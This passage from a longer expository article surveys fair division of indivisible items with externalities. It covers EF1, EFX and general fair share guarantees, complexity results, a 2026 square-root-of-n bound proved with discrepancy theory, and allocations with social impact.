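When no rule applies, at most 12 items remain, and their differences can form only a limited number of combinations. A computer program checked all of them and found an EF1 assignment for each in which no two agents envy each other. The algorithm splits the set-aside items evenly between the two agents who care about them. If one item is left over, an agent who envies the other can take it, because the other does not envy them back.

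This method would be hard to extend to more agents. With three agents, an item has six differences, one for each ordered pair of agents, so there are $2^6 = 64$ possible kinds of item. With four agents, there are twelve differences and $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ kinds. Aziz and colleagues conjectured that the condition about chores is unnecessary for three agents with values of 0 or 1. For larger groups, they thought the number of items that must be disregarded might grow with the number of agents.

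### General fair share

Another approach is to return to proportionality and allow one exception. In 2017 Vincent Conitzer, Rupert Freeman and Nisarg Shah did this for public decisions, in which a group chooses one option on each of several issues. Dividing items with additive externalities is a special case, where each item is an issue and the options are the people who could get it.

In their version, an agent's share is $1/n$ of the utility she would get if every decision went her way. An outcome passes if, for each agent, changing a single decision to her favourite option would give her at least her share. They showed that such an outcome always exists if values are positive.

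Aziz and colleagues show that it may not exist when people can suffer losses. Suppose two rivals divide three contracts, and each values winning a contract at 0 and seeing the other win it at −100. Each one's best outcome is worth 0, so her share is also 0. But one of them wins at most one contract, which leaves her with −200 or less. Changing one decision would bring her to at most −100, which is still below her share.

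Their *general fair share* therefore starts from the worst outcome:

$$\text{GFS}_i = \sum_x \min_j V_i(j,x) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \Big(\max_j V_i(j,x) - \min_j V_i(j,x)\Big).$$

The general fair share guarantees an agent at least $1/n$ of the possible improvement from her worst outcome to her best. Each rival's worst outcome is −300 and her best is 0, so her general fair share is −300 + 300/2 = −150. The rival with one contract has −200, which is below this share. But changing one decision would bring her to −100, so the assignment satisfies *general fair share up to one item*, or GFS1. If the other rival won all three contracts, the assignment would fail GFS1, because changing one decision would bring the loser only from −300 to −200.

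A GFS1 assignment always exists, even with losses and chores. The agents can find one by taking turns. On her turn, an agent picks the undecided item for which her best and worst outcomes differ most, and gives it to whomever she likes. Maya, who wanted to hear Noah play the piano, could use her turn to give it to him.

By the last agent's first turn, the others have decided $n-1$ items, so the item she decides matters to her at least as much as the item she ranks $n$th. Her second decision matters at least as much as the item she ranks $2n$th, and so on. Each decision is therefore worth at least as much as the average of the next $n$ items on her list. So even the last agent gets at least $1/n$ of the possible improvement on everything except her top $n$ items, and one further decision in her favour makes up for those.

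If there are no more items than agents, every assignment satisfies GFS1, because an agent would always reach her share if she could choose who receives the item that matters most to her. Giving the piano to Olga therefore satisfies GFS1, although it leaves Maya with nothing to listen to.

The full general fair share is a stronger standard, but it is no stronger than the average share, the value an agent would expect if each item went to someone at random. This is because, under random assignment, she has at least a $1/n$ chance of her best outcome for each item and otherwise gets no less than her worst. Swap stability guarantees the average share, so it also guarantees the general fair share.

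### Deciding whether an EFX assignment exists

The patent example shows that some problems have no EFX assignment, but not how to identify them. Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Complexity of Fair Division of Indivisible Items with Externalities* that deciding whether a problem has an EFX assignment is NP-complete, even with three agents and no chores.

Their proof encodes the NP-hard problem of splitting an even number of whole numbers into two groups with equal size and equal sum. They first add the same large constant to every number, so that all the numbers are roughly equal. Suppose the new numbers add up to $2H$. Each new number becomes an ordinary item, worth that number to whoever gets it and nothing to anyone else. They also add two special items.

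| | First special item | Second special item |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Worth $H$ if she has it | Worth 1 if she has it, but a huge loss if agent 2 has it |
| Agent 2 | Worth 1 if he has it, but a huge loss if agent 1 has it | Worth $H$ if he has it |
| Agent 3 | Worth $H/2$ if she has it | Worth $H/2$ if she has it |

Suppose agent 3 gets both special items. If agent 1 disregards the second one, agent 3's bundle still contains an item worth $H$ to agent 1, so she needs ordinary items worth at least $H$ to be free of envy. Agent 2 also needs at least $H$, by the same argument with the special items swapped. The ordinary items are worth only $2H$ in total, so agents 1 and 2 must each get exactly half of that value. Agent 3 then does not envy either of them, because her own bundle is also worth $H$ to her.

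Deligkas and colleagues checked every other placement of the special items and showed that none can give an EFX assignment. An EFX assignment therefore exists exactly when the numbers can be split.

This proof needs many different values. A second proof needs only six values and three kinds of item, but many agents. It uses one agent for each link in a network to encode the problem of cutting the network into equal halves while breaking as few links as possible.

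The problem becomes tractable if there are both few agents and few distinct values. Two items are interchangeable if every agent values them equally, whoever receives them, so an algorithm only has to consider how many items of each kind each agent gets. In the patent example, there are $3^7 = 2{,}187$ ways to assign the seven items to three firms. But the licences are identical, so there are only 28 ways to divide them and three possible owners for the patent, which leaves 84 cases to check.

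With $n$ agents and $d$ distinct values, there are at most $d^{n^2}$ kinds of item. If $n$ and $d$ are fixed, the number of unknowns doesn't grow with the number of items, so a known method for integer programs can solve the problem efficiently. The same approach can find envy-free and EF1 assignments if they exist. The guarantee is mainly theoretical, because three agents and six values already allow $6^9$, or about ten million, kinds of item.

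### Maximising welfare or a product of utilities

Maximising welfare is easy under additive externalities, but NP-hard for friends on neighbouring plots. Deligkas and colleagues note that, with additive externalities, each item can go to whichever agent makes the sum of everyone's values highest. The three firms' values for the patent add up to 49 if Alder has it and 40 if Birch or Cedar does, so Alder should get it. Their values for a licence add up to 53 whoever has it. Giving everything to Alder would therefore maximise welfare, so pursuing this aim does little to prevent envy.

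Caragiannis and colleagues showed that, without externalities and with additive values, maximising the *product* of agents' utilities gives an assignment that is both EF1 and Pareto optimal. Deligkas and colleagues give an example where this fails with externalities. Suppose Rhea, Sol and Tia divide four identical bicycles. Rhea and Sol each gain 1 from every bicycle they get. Tia gains 1 from each of her own and 1 from each of Sol's, because he lets her borrow them.

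| Bicycles for Rhea, Sol and Tia | Utilities | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 0 | 1, 3, 3 | 9 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 8 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 6 |

The product is highest when Sol gets three bicycles, because each bicycle he gets also counts for Tia. But Rhea then envies him even if we disregard one of his bicycles. The last assignment in the table is EF1, but its product is much lower.

For values of 0 or 1, as in this example, EF1 and EFX are the same. Every contributing item has size 1, so if disregarding one ends the envy, disregarding any other does too. The result of Aziz and colleagues for three agents therefore also guarantees an EFX assignment. Deligkas and colleagues also show that 0 and 1 can stand for any two values, which can differ from agent to agent, since rescaling an agent's values doesn't change whom she envies.

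### Externalities that cancel

In some cases the externalities make no difference to envy at all. Deligkas and colleagues suppose that agent $i$ gets $v_i(x)$ from having item $x$ herself, and that if agent $j$ has it she gets

$$V_i(j, x) = \big(1 - \tau_{ij}\,\mu_i(x)\big)\, v_i(x), \qquad \tau_{ij} > 0.$$

The number $\tau_{ij}$ depends only on the other agent, and is small for a close friend. The number $\mu_i(x)$ depends only on the item, and shows how much it matters to $i$ that she has this item herself. For example, it could be large for a toothbrush and small for a television. The difference is then

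$$\Delta_{ij}(x) = v_i(x) - \big(1 - \tau_{ij}\,\mu_i(x)\big)\, v_i(x) = \tau_{ij}\,\mu_i(x)\, v_i(x).$$

Define an ordinary value $u_i(x) = \mu_i(x)\,v_i(x)$, and write $u_i(S)$ for the total over a bundle $S$. Agent $i$ envies $j$ if

$$\tau_{ij}\, u_i(\pi_j) > \tau_{ij}\, u_i(\pi_i),$$

and dividing by $\tau_{ij}$ leaves $u_i(\pi_j) > u_i(\pi_i)$, which is envy in a standard problem with no externalities. The same division works after we disregard an item, so EF1 and EFX also carry over. An EF1 assignment therefore always exists, and agents can find one by taking turns if there are no chores.

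One application is to teams. Suppose a player values an item at 10 if she has it, 6 if a teammate has it and 0 if an opponent has it, and values other items in the same proportions. She gains 40% of an item's value if she has it instead of a teammate, and all of its value if she has it instead of an opponent. Her envy of a teammate is therefore weaker than her envy of an opponent, but it arises in exactly the same circumstances.

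Nora, who borrows things from Omar and Petra, also fits this form because every difference is 80% − 10% = 70% of the item's value. More generally, in the network model of Ghodsi and colleagues, the difference is $(w_{ii} - w_{ji})\,v_i(x)$. The externalities cancel whenever each agent benefits more from her own items than from any other single agent's.

The important condition is that an agent's lists of differences for different people are *proportional*. Birch's lists are not proportional, because a licence is worth 5 to Birch in both comparisons, while the patent is worth three times as much in the comparison with Cedar as in the one with Alder.

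The reduction also applies only to envy. Nora still gains from what her friends receive, so her total utility and the group's welfare depend on the externalities.

### The conjecture for values of 0 or 1

These results left open whether an EF1 assignment always exists when externalities don't cancel. Deligkas and colleagues conjectured that it does for any number of agents if all values are 0 or 1, which would also guarantee an EFX assignment. They were more sceptical that one always exists for general values.

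The conjecture went well beyond the cases already proved. Proving it for just three agents without chores had taken a long list of rules and a computer search, and Deligkas and colleagues reported many failed attempts at a general proof. Connor and colleagues refuted it in January 2026.

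## 2026: how much envy cannot be avoided

Two agents can always reach an EF1 assignment, however much each cares about what the other gets. In January 2026, Connor and colleagues proved that large groups sometimes can't, even if every value is 0 or 1 and there are no chores. With $n$ agents, ending one agent's envy of another can require disregarding on the order of $\sqrt n$ items. They also proved that a number of this order is always enough, and gave a fast algorithm for finding such an assignment. Quadrupling the number of agents therefore roughly doubles the number of items that may have to be disregarded, no matter how many there are to divide.

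### A yardstick for each person

Agent $i$ envies agent $j$ when the differences $\Delta_{ij}(x) = V_i(i,x) - V_i(j,x)$ add up to more over $j$'s bundle than over her own. In effect, she values items with a separate function $\Delta_{ij}$ for each agent $j$ she compares herself with. Without externalities, these functions are the same for every $j$, but with them, $n$ agents can have $n(n-1)$ different functions in total.

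Connor and colleagues showed that these yardsticks can be anything at all. For any numbers $\Delta_{ij}(x)$, setting

$$V_i(i,x) = 1, \qquad V_i(j,x) = 1 - \Delta_{ij}(x)$$

gives a problem with exactly those differences. If every difference is 0 or 1, so is every value, and no item is a chore. Anyone looking for a counterexample can therefore choose the yardsticks freely and work out the externalities afterwards. (The yardsticks are no use for studying welfare, because problems with quite different utilities can have the same differences.)

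### Splitting items so that the yardsticks agree

One way to prevent envy is to make the bundles nearly equal by every measure. Discrepancy theory, a branch of mathematics, studies how close to equal they can be.

Suppose two people divide items a, b, c and d, and there are four yardsticks. The first counts all the items, the second only a and b, the third only a and c, and the fourth only a and d.

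| Split | All items | a and b | a and c | a and d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a / b, c, d | 1–3 | 1–1 | 1–1 | 1–1 |
| a, b / c, d | 2–2 | 2–0 | 1–1 | 1–1 |

The last three yardsticks are satisfied only if a is in one bundle and b, c and d are in the other, but that split is 1 against 3 on the first yardstick. Every split is therefore at least one item away from half on some yardstick.

Suppose there are $N$ yardsticks and a million items, each worth between 0 and 1 on every yardstick. If we tossed a coin for each item, a yardstick on which every item is worth 1 would typically be off by about 500. But Joel Spencer proved in 1985 that some split is off by at most a constant times $\sqrt N$ on every yardstick, however many items there are.

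To see why the number of items doesn't matter, imagine splitting every item equally between the bundles, which satisfies every yardstick exactly. As long as more than $N$ items are split, we can shift pieces between the bundles until another item is whole, without changing any yardstick's totals. Only the last $N$ items cause any error, and Spencer's theorem is about how to place them well.

In *Almost Envy-Freeness for Groups*, Manurangsi and Suksompong (2021) used these results to study groups whose members share a bundle but value it differently. For example, some residents of a neighbourhood might want library books and others exercise equipment. For two groups with $n$ members in total, they proved that the number of items one may have to disregard is of order $\sqrt n$.

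An agent with externalities resembles such a group, with each of her yardsticks corresponding to a member. But a group member compares her bundle with every other group's, while $\Delta_{ij}$ matters only when $i$ compares herself with $j$. This may be why small counterexamples are easier to find for groups. Manurangsi and Suksompong report that EF1 can already fail for two groups of three people.

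### Why about √n items are enough

Equalizing the bundles on all $n(n-1)$ measures would cause errors of order $\sqrt{n(n-1)}$, or roughly $n$. Connor and colleagues reduce this to order $\sqrt n$ because agent $i$'s bundle only has to be balanced on $2(n-1)$ measures: the $n-1$ that she uses for other people and the $n-1$ that other people use for her.

They rely on a theorem from *Tight Lower Bound for Multicolor Discrepancy* (Manurangsi and Meka, 2025). If each of $k$ bundles has its own list of at most $N$ yardsticks, some split gives every bundle $1/k$ of the total on every yardstick in its list, with an error of order $\sqrt N$.

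The proof divides the agents into two halves and splits the items between the halves. It then does the same within each half, and so on, until each agent has a bundle of her own. The first split must satisfy up to $kN$ yardsticks, so its error is of order $\sqrt{kN}$. But $k/2$ agents share that error, so each bears only

$$\frac{\sqrt{kN}}{k/2} = 2\sqrt{\frac{N}{k}}.$$

Each round has half as many yardsticks to satisfy as the one before, but also half as many agents to share the error. The error per agent therefore grows by a factor of $\sqrt 2$ each round and reaches $\sqrt{2N}$ in the last, when only two agents are left. If $k$ is a power of two, the errors from all rounds add up to less than $4.83\sqrt N$ times the constant in the theorem for two-way splits. This bound no longer depends on the number of bundles.

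This theorem needs values between 0 and 1, whereas a real yardstick might have to cover a house and a teaspoon, as well as things the agent doesn't want. Connor and colleagues therefore replace each yardstick with four. Let $T$ be the error that the theorem allows, and call the $6Tn$ items with the biggest differences on a yardstick, positive or negative, its *large* items. The four new yardsticks are:

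- the number of large items with positive differences
- the number of large items with negative differences
- the total of the small positive differences
- the total size of the small negative differences.

The last two use the smallest large item as their unit, so no small item counts for more than 1.

Suppose $i$ still envies $j$ after such a split. We disregard the large items that $j$ has and $i$ would rather have herself, and the large items that $i$ has and would rather $j$ had. There are at most $7T$ items of each kind, so we disregard at most $14T$ in total.

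The remaining large items are all where $i$ wants them. There are at least $4T$ of these, because a fair share of the large items is $6T$ and each of the two counts can be off by at most $T$. They count for at least $4T$ units in favour of $i$'s position. The small items can count for at most $4T$ units against it, so the envy is gone. (If there are fewer than $6Tn$ items, they are all large and the argument is even simpler.)

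Each bundle now has $4 \times 2(n-1) = 8(n-1)$ yardsticks, so $T$ and $14T$ are both of order $\sqrt n$. A 2017 algorithm by Avi Levy, Harishchandra Ramadas and Thomas Rothvoss finds the splits quickly and without randomness.

The constants are large, though. Even if the constant for two-way splits is 1, the smallest value that Manurangsi and Meka allow, $14T$ is about $190\sqrt n$. For 100 agents that is about 1,900 items, so the bound guarantees nothing unless the bundles are bigger than that.

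The algorithm also does not use differences in taste. If one firm wants only patents and another wants only licences, the algorithm is designed to give each firm about half of the patents and half of the licences. Giving all the patents to the first firm and all the licences to the second would leave both better off and neither envious.

### Agents who count opposite items

To show that no method can do much better in the worst case, Connor and colleagues constructed a problem in which one agent's bundle must be an almost perfect sample of all the items. Suppose $n$ is odd. Agent 1 counts every item equally. The other agents form $q = (n-1)/2$ pairs, and each pair has its own set $S$ of items.

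| | Counts, when comparing with agent 1 | Counts, when comparing with anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| First member of the pair | Items in $S$ | Items outside $S$ |
| Second member of the pair | Items outside $S$ | Items in $S$ |

Suppose nobody envies anybody, and agent 1 has $a$ items from $S$ and $b$ items from outside it. The first member has at least $a$ items from $S$, or she would envy agent 1. The second member has at least $b$ outside items for the same reason, and the first member has at least as many outside items as the second. So the first member has at least $a + b$ items. By the same reasoning, so does the second.

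This is true of every pair, so everyone has at least as many items as agent 1. But agent 1 would envy anyone who had more, so all the bundles must be the same size. Both members of the pair therefore have exactly $a$ items from $S$ and $b$ from outside it.

Nobody except agent 1 can have more items from $S$ than the second member does, or she would envy them. So nobody, including agent 1, has more than $a$ items from $S$, and $a$ must be at least $|S|/n$. Similarly, $b$ must be at least $1/n$ of the outside items. Since $a + b$ is $1/n$ of all the items, neither can exceed its minimum. Agent 1 must therefore have exactly $1/n$ of $S$ and of every other pair's set.

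If each comparison may disregard $c$ items, the steps give weaker bounds, and Connor and colleagues show that agent 1's share of each set can be off by at most $6c$. They then need only a collection of sets such that every possible bundle is far off on at least one of them.

The four sets in the earlier example are the start of such a collection, which comes from a pattern called a Hadamard matrix. Giving each item a twin and replacing each set with two new ones doubles the collection. Both new sets keep the old set's items, but one adds the twins of those items and the other adds the twins of the items the old set leaves out. This gives eight sets drawn from eight items, then sixteen sets drawn from sixteen, and so on. Apart from the set of all items, each set contains half the items, and any two of these half-sized sets share a quarter of the items.

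These sets aren't enough by themselves, because agent 1's fair share of each item would be only $1/n$, and she could receive nothing and still be off by less than half an item on every set. Manurangsi and Meka solve this by including many copies of each item. With $q$ copies, agent 1's fair share of each kind of item is $q/n$, just under a half. Since she can only receive a whole number of copies, she is off by almost half an item on every kind, whatever she gets.

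The way the sets overlap prevents these errors from cancelling everywhere. Let $z_\ell$ be the error on kind $\ell$, and $e_i$ the resulting error on set $i$. Leaving out kind 1, which belongs to every set,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{q} e_i^2 \;\ge\; \frac q4 \sum_{\ell=2}^{q} z_\ell^2 \;\ge\; \frac q4\,(q-1)\Big(\frac qn\Big)^2.$$

The average squared error is at least about $(q-1)/16$, so at least one set is off by about $\sqrt{q-1}/4$ or more. No set can be off by more than $6c$, so $c$ must be at least about $\sqrt{q-1}/24$, which grows like $\sqrt n$.

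This works because of the copies. Manurangsi and Suksompong's earlier lower bound did not use them, and would be of order $\sqrt{q/n}$ here, which doesn't grow with the number of agents.

The construction uses only yardsticks of 0 or 1, so it refutes the conjecture that an EF1 assignment always exists for such values. In terms of externalities, every agent gets 1 from each item she receives. The first member of a pair also gets 1 from each item outside $S$ that goes to agent 1, and from each item in $S$ that goes to anyone else.

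Connor and colleagues also give a version with simpler relationships, in which each agent cares only about what it and agent 1 receive. Suppose agent 1 is a dominant firm that cares only about its own items. The first member of each pair loses 1 for each item in $S$ that the dominant firm gets, and gains nothing from getting those items itself. It gains 1 for each item outside $S$ that either it or the dominant firm gets. The second member has the same preferences with $S$ and its complement exchanged.

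The values now include −1, but the differences are the same as before, so the $\sqrt n$ bound still applies. Each small firm has only two yardsticks, one for the dominant firm and one for everyone else. When an agent's yardsticks are proportional, the externalities cancel and EF1 assignments always exist. A small firm's two yardsticks are as far from proportional as possible, because each counts exactly the items the other leaves out.

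### How many agents it takes

The bound that Connor and colleagues print is

$$c \;\ge\; \frac{\sqrt{(n-1)/2 - 1}}{96}.$$

This rules out EF1 only if the right-hand side is more than 1, which requires $(n-1)/2 - 1 > 96^2 = 9{,}216$. The smallest odd number of agents that satisfies this is 18,437.

A more careful calculation gives a much smaller number. The 96 is 6 times 16, and the 16 comes from a general theorem of Manurangsi and Meka. One factor of 2 in it allows for values of $q$ that aren't powers of two. Another allows for fair shares that might be only a quarter of an item away from a whole number, whereas here they are almost half an item away. If $q$ is a power of two, neither is necessary, and the argument above gives

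$$c \;\ge\; \frac{q}{n}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{q-1}}{12}.$$

With $q = 1{,}024$, and so $n = 2{,}049$, the right-hand side is 1.33, so EF1 is impossible. This counterexample has $1{,}024^2 = 1{,}048{,}576$ items, or about 512 per agent. With $q = 512$ the right-hand side is only 0.94, which does not rule out EF1.

That still leaves a huge gap, since Aziz and colleagues proved guarantees only for up to three agents. Nobody has shown whether EF1 is always possible for a dozen heirs or a league of thirty teams. The open problems that Connor and colleagues list include finding a small, explicit counterexample and finding the largest group for which EF1 is guaranteed.

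No smaller counterexample seems to have appeared since. In July, *Delegated Fair Division* (Deligkas, Fasoulakis and colleagues, 2026) cited the $\sqrt n$ result in its review of work on externalities but mentioned no smaller case.

### A lottery that nobody can manipulate

The $\sqrt n$ algorithm uses agents' reported values as given, and its guarantee does not discourage lying. Connor and colleagues also give a randomised procedure that is strategyproof on average, adapted from one that Xiaolin Bu and Biaoshuai Tao designed for problems without externalities. The adapted procedure divides the items into $n$ bundles that are nearly equal by all $n(n-1)$ measures, then assigns the bundles at random.

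Each agent gets each item with probability $1/n$, so her expected utility is her average share whatever anyone reports, and even a coalition of agents can't change it. Maya, who only wants to hear Noah play the piano, has a one-in-three chance of hearing him whatever she or her siblings say.

This kind of truthfulness is easy to achieve. A procedure that ignored the reports and gave each item to a random person would be just as truthful and would leave everyone's expected utility unchanged. The reports only make the bundles more equal. An agent can't raise her expected utility by lying or by being honest, so she has little reason to work out $n-1$ yardsticks carefully. But the fairness guarantee depends on how accurate the reported yardsticks are. Someone who enjoys gambling might even misreport on purpose to make the bundles less equal.

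The guarantee is also weaker than before. Any agent might get any bundle, so every pair of bundles has to be acceptable by every yardstick, and the number of disregarded items rises from order $\sqrt n$ to order $n$.

Connor and colleagues ask whether a matching lower bound exists. A result of Manurangsi and Meka implies one for procedures that must be fair however the bundles are handed out. They proved that for some collections of $N$ yardsticks, with values of 0 or 1, any division into $n$ bundles leaves some bundle at least $\sqrt{N-1}/16$ away from its fair share. If disregarding $c$ items were always enough, no two bundles could differ by more than $c$ on any yardstick, so every bundle would be within $c$ of its fair share. Externalities can produce any yardsticks, so we can take $N = n(n-1)$, and $c$ must be at least about $n/16$. A truthful procedure that doesn't need every ordering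 of the bundles to be fair might still do better.

### Items with a social impact

EF1 is always possible in one structured case, where the externalities fall on society rather than on other agents. *Fair Division with Social Impact* (Flammini, Greco and Varricchio, 2024) gives the example of a government that assigns green strategies to companies. Each company cares about its own profit, while the public benefits from lower emissions.

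In their model, agent $i$ values item $x$ at $v_i(x) \ge 0$, and society gains $s_i(x) \ge 0$ if she gets it. One can treat society as an extra agent who is affected by what everyone else receives. Society never receives a bundle, so no one can swap with it, and the other agents can reach an EF1 assignment by taking turns as usual. But a fair assignment may benefit society much less than the best one would.

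*Dividing Indivisible Items for the Benefit of All* (Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two items of laboratory equipment. Reliable Bill would produce an impact of 10 with each item, and sloppy Joe an impact of 1. The assignment with the most impact gives Bill both, for a total of 20. But if Joe values the items, he envies Bill even if we disregard one of Bill's items. EF1 requires giving them one each, which lowers the total impact to 11.

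The loss can be much greater in larger groups. Suppose ten people value 90 items equally, but only one person would do any good with the items. Under EF1 she can have at most nine, so the impact is at most a tenth of what it could be. Flammini and colleagues proved that with $n$ agents, no EF1 procedure can guarantee more than $1/n$ of the best possible impact. Their algorithm guarantees a share of order $1/n^2$ in general. This guarantee improves to $1/n$ if all agents rank the items in the same order, or if each comparison may disregard two items instead of one.

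They also consider agents who are *socially aware*. Such an agent doesn't object to another's bundle if it does more good where it is. Formally, $i$ has no complaint about $j$ if

$$v_i(\pi_i) \ge v_i(\pi_j) \quad\text{or}\quad s_i(\pi_j) < s_j(\pi_j).$$

With this change, some assignment always has the highest possible impact and satisfies EF1, meaning any remaining complaint disappears when we disregard one item.

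Deligkas and Eiben's group found that agents can reach such an assignment by taking turns. On her turn, an agent picks her favourite among the remaining items for which nobody would have a greater impact than she would, and skips her turn if there are none. Every item therefore goes to an agent who would have the greatest impact with it. If $i$ still has a complaint about $j$, then $i$ would have as much impact as $j$ with every item that $j$ has. Since $i$ could have picked any of these items, the usual round-robin argument applies, and disregarding $j$'s first pick removes the complaint.

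This can require agents to accept very unequal assignments, because even a tiny difference in impact can rule out a complaint. If Bill's impact were 10.01 per item and Joe's were 10, Bill could get a hundred items and Joe none, and the assignment would still count as fair.

It also requires everyone to be socially aware. If a single agent isn't, a fair assignment with the highest impact may not exist, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is NP-hard even with two agents.
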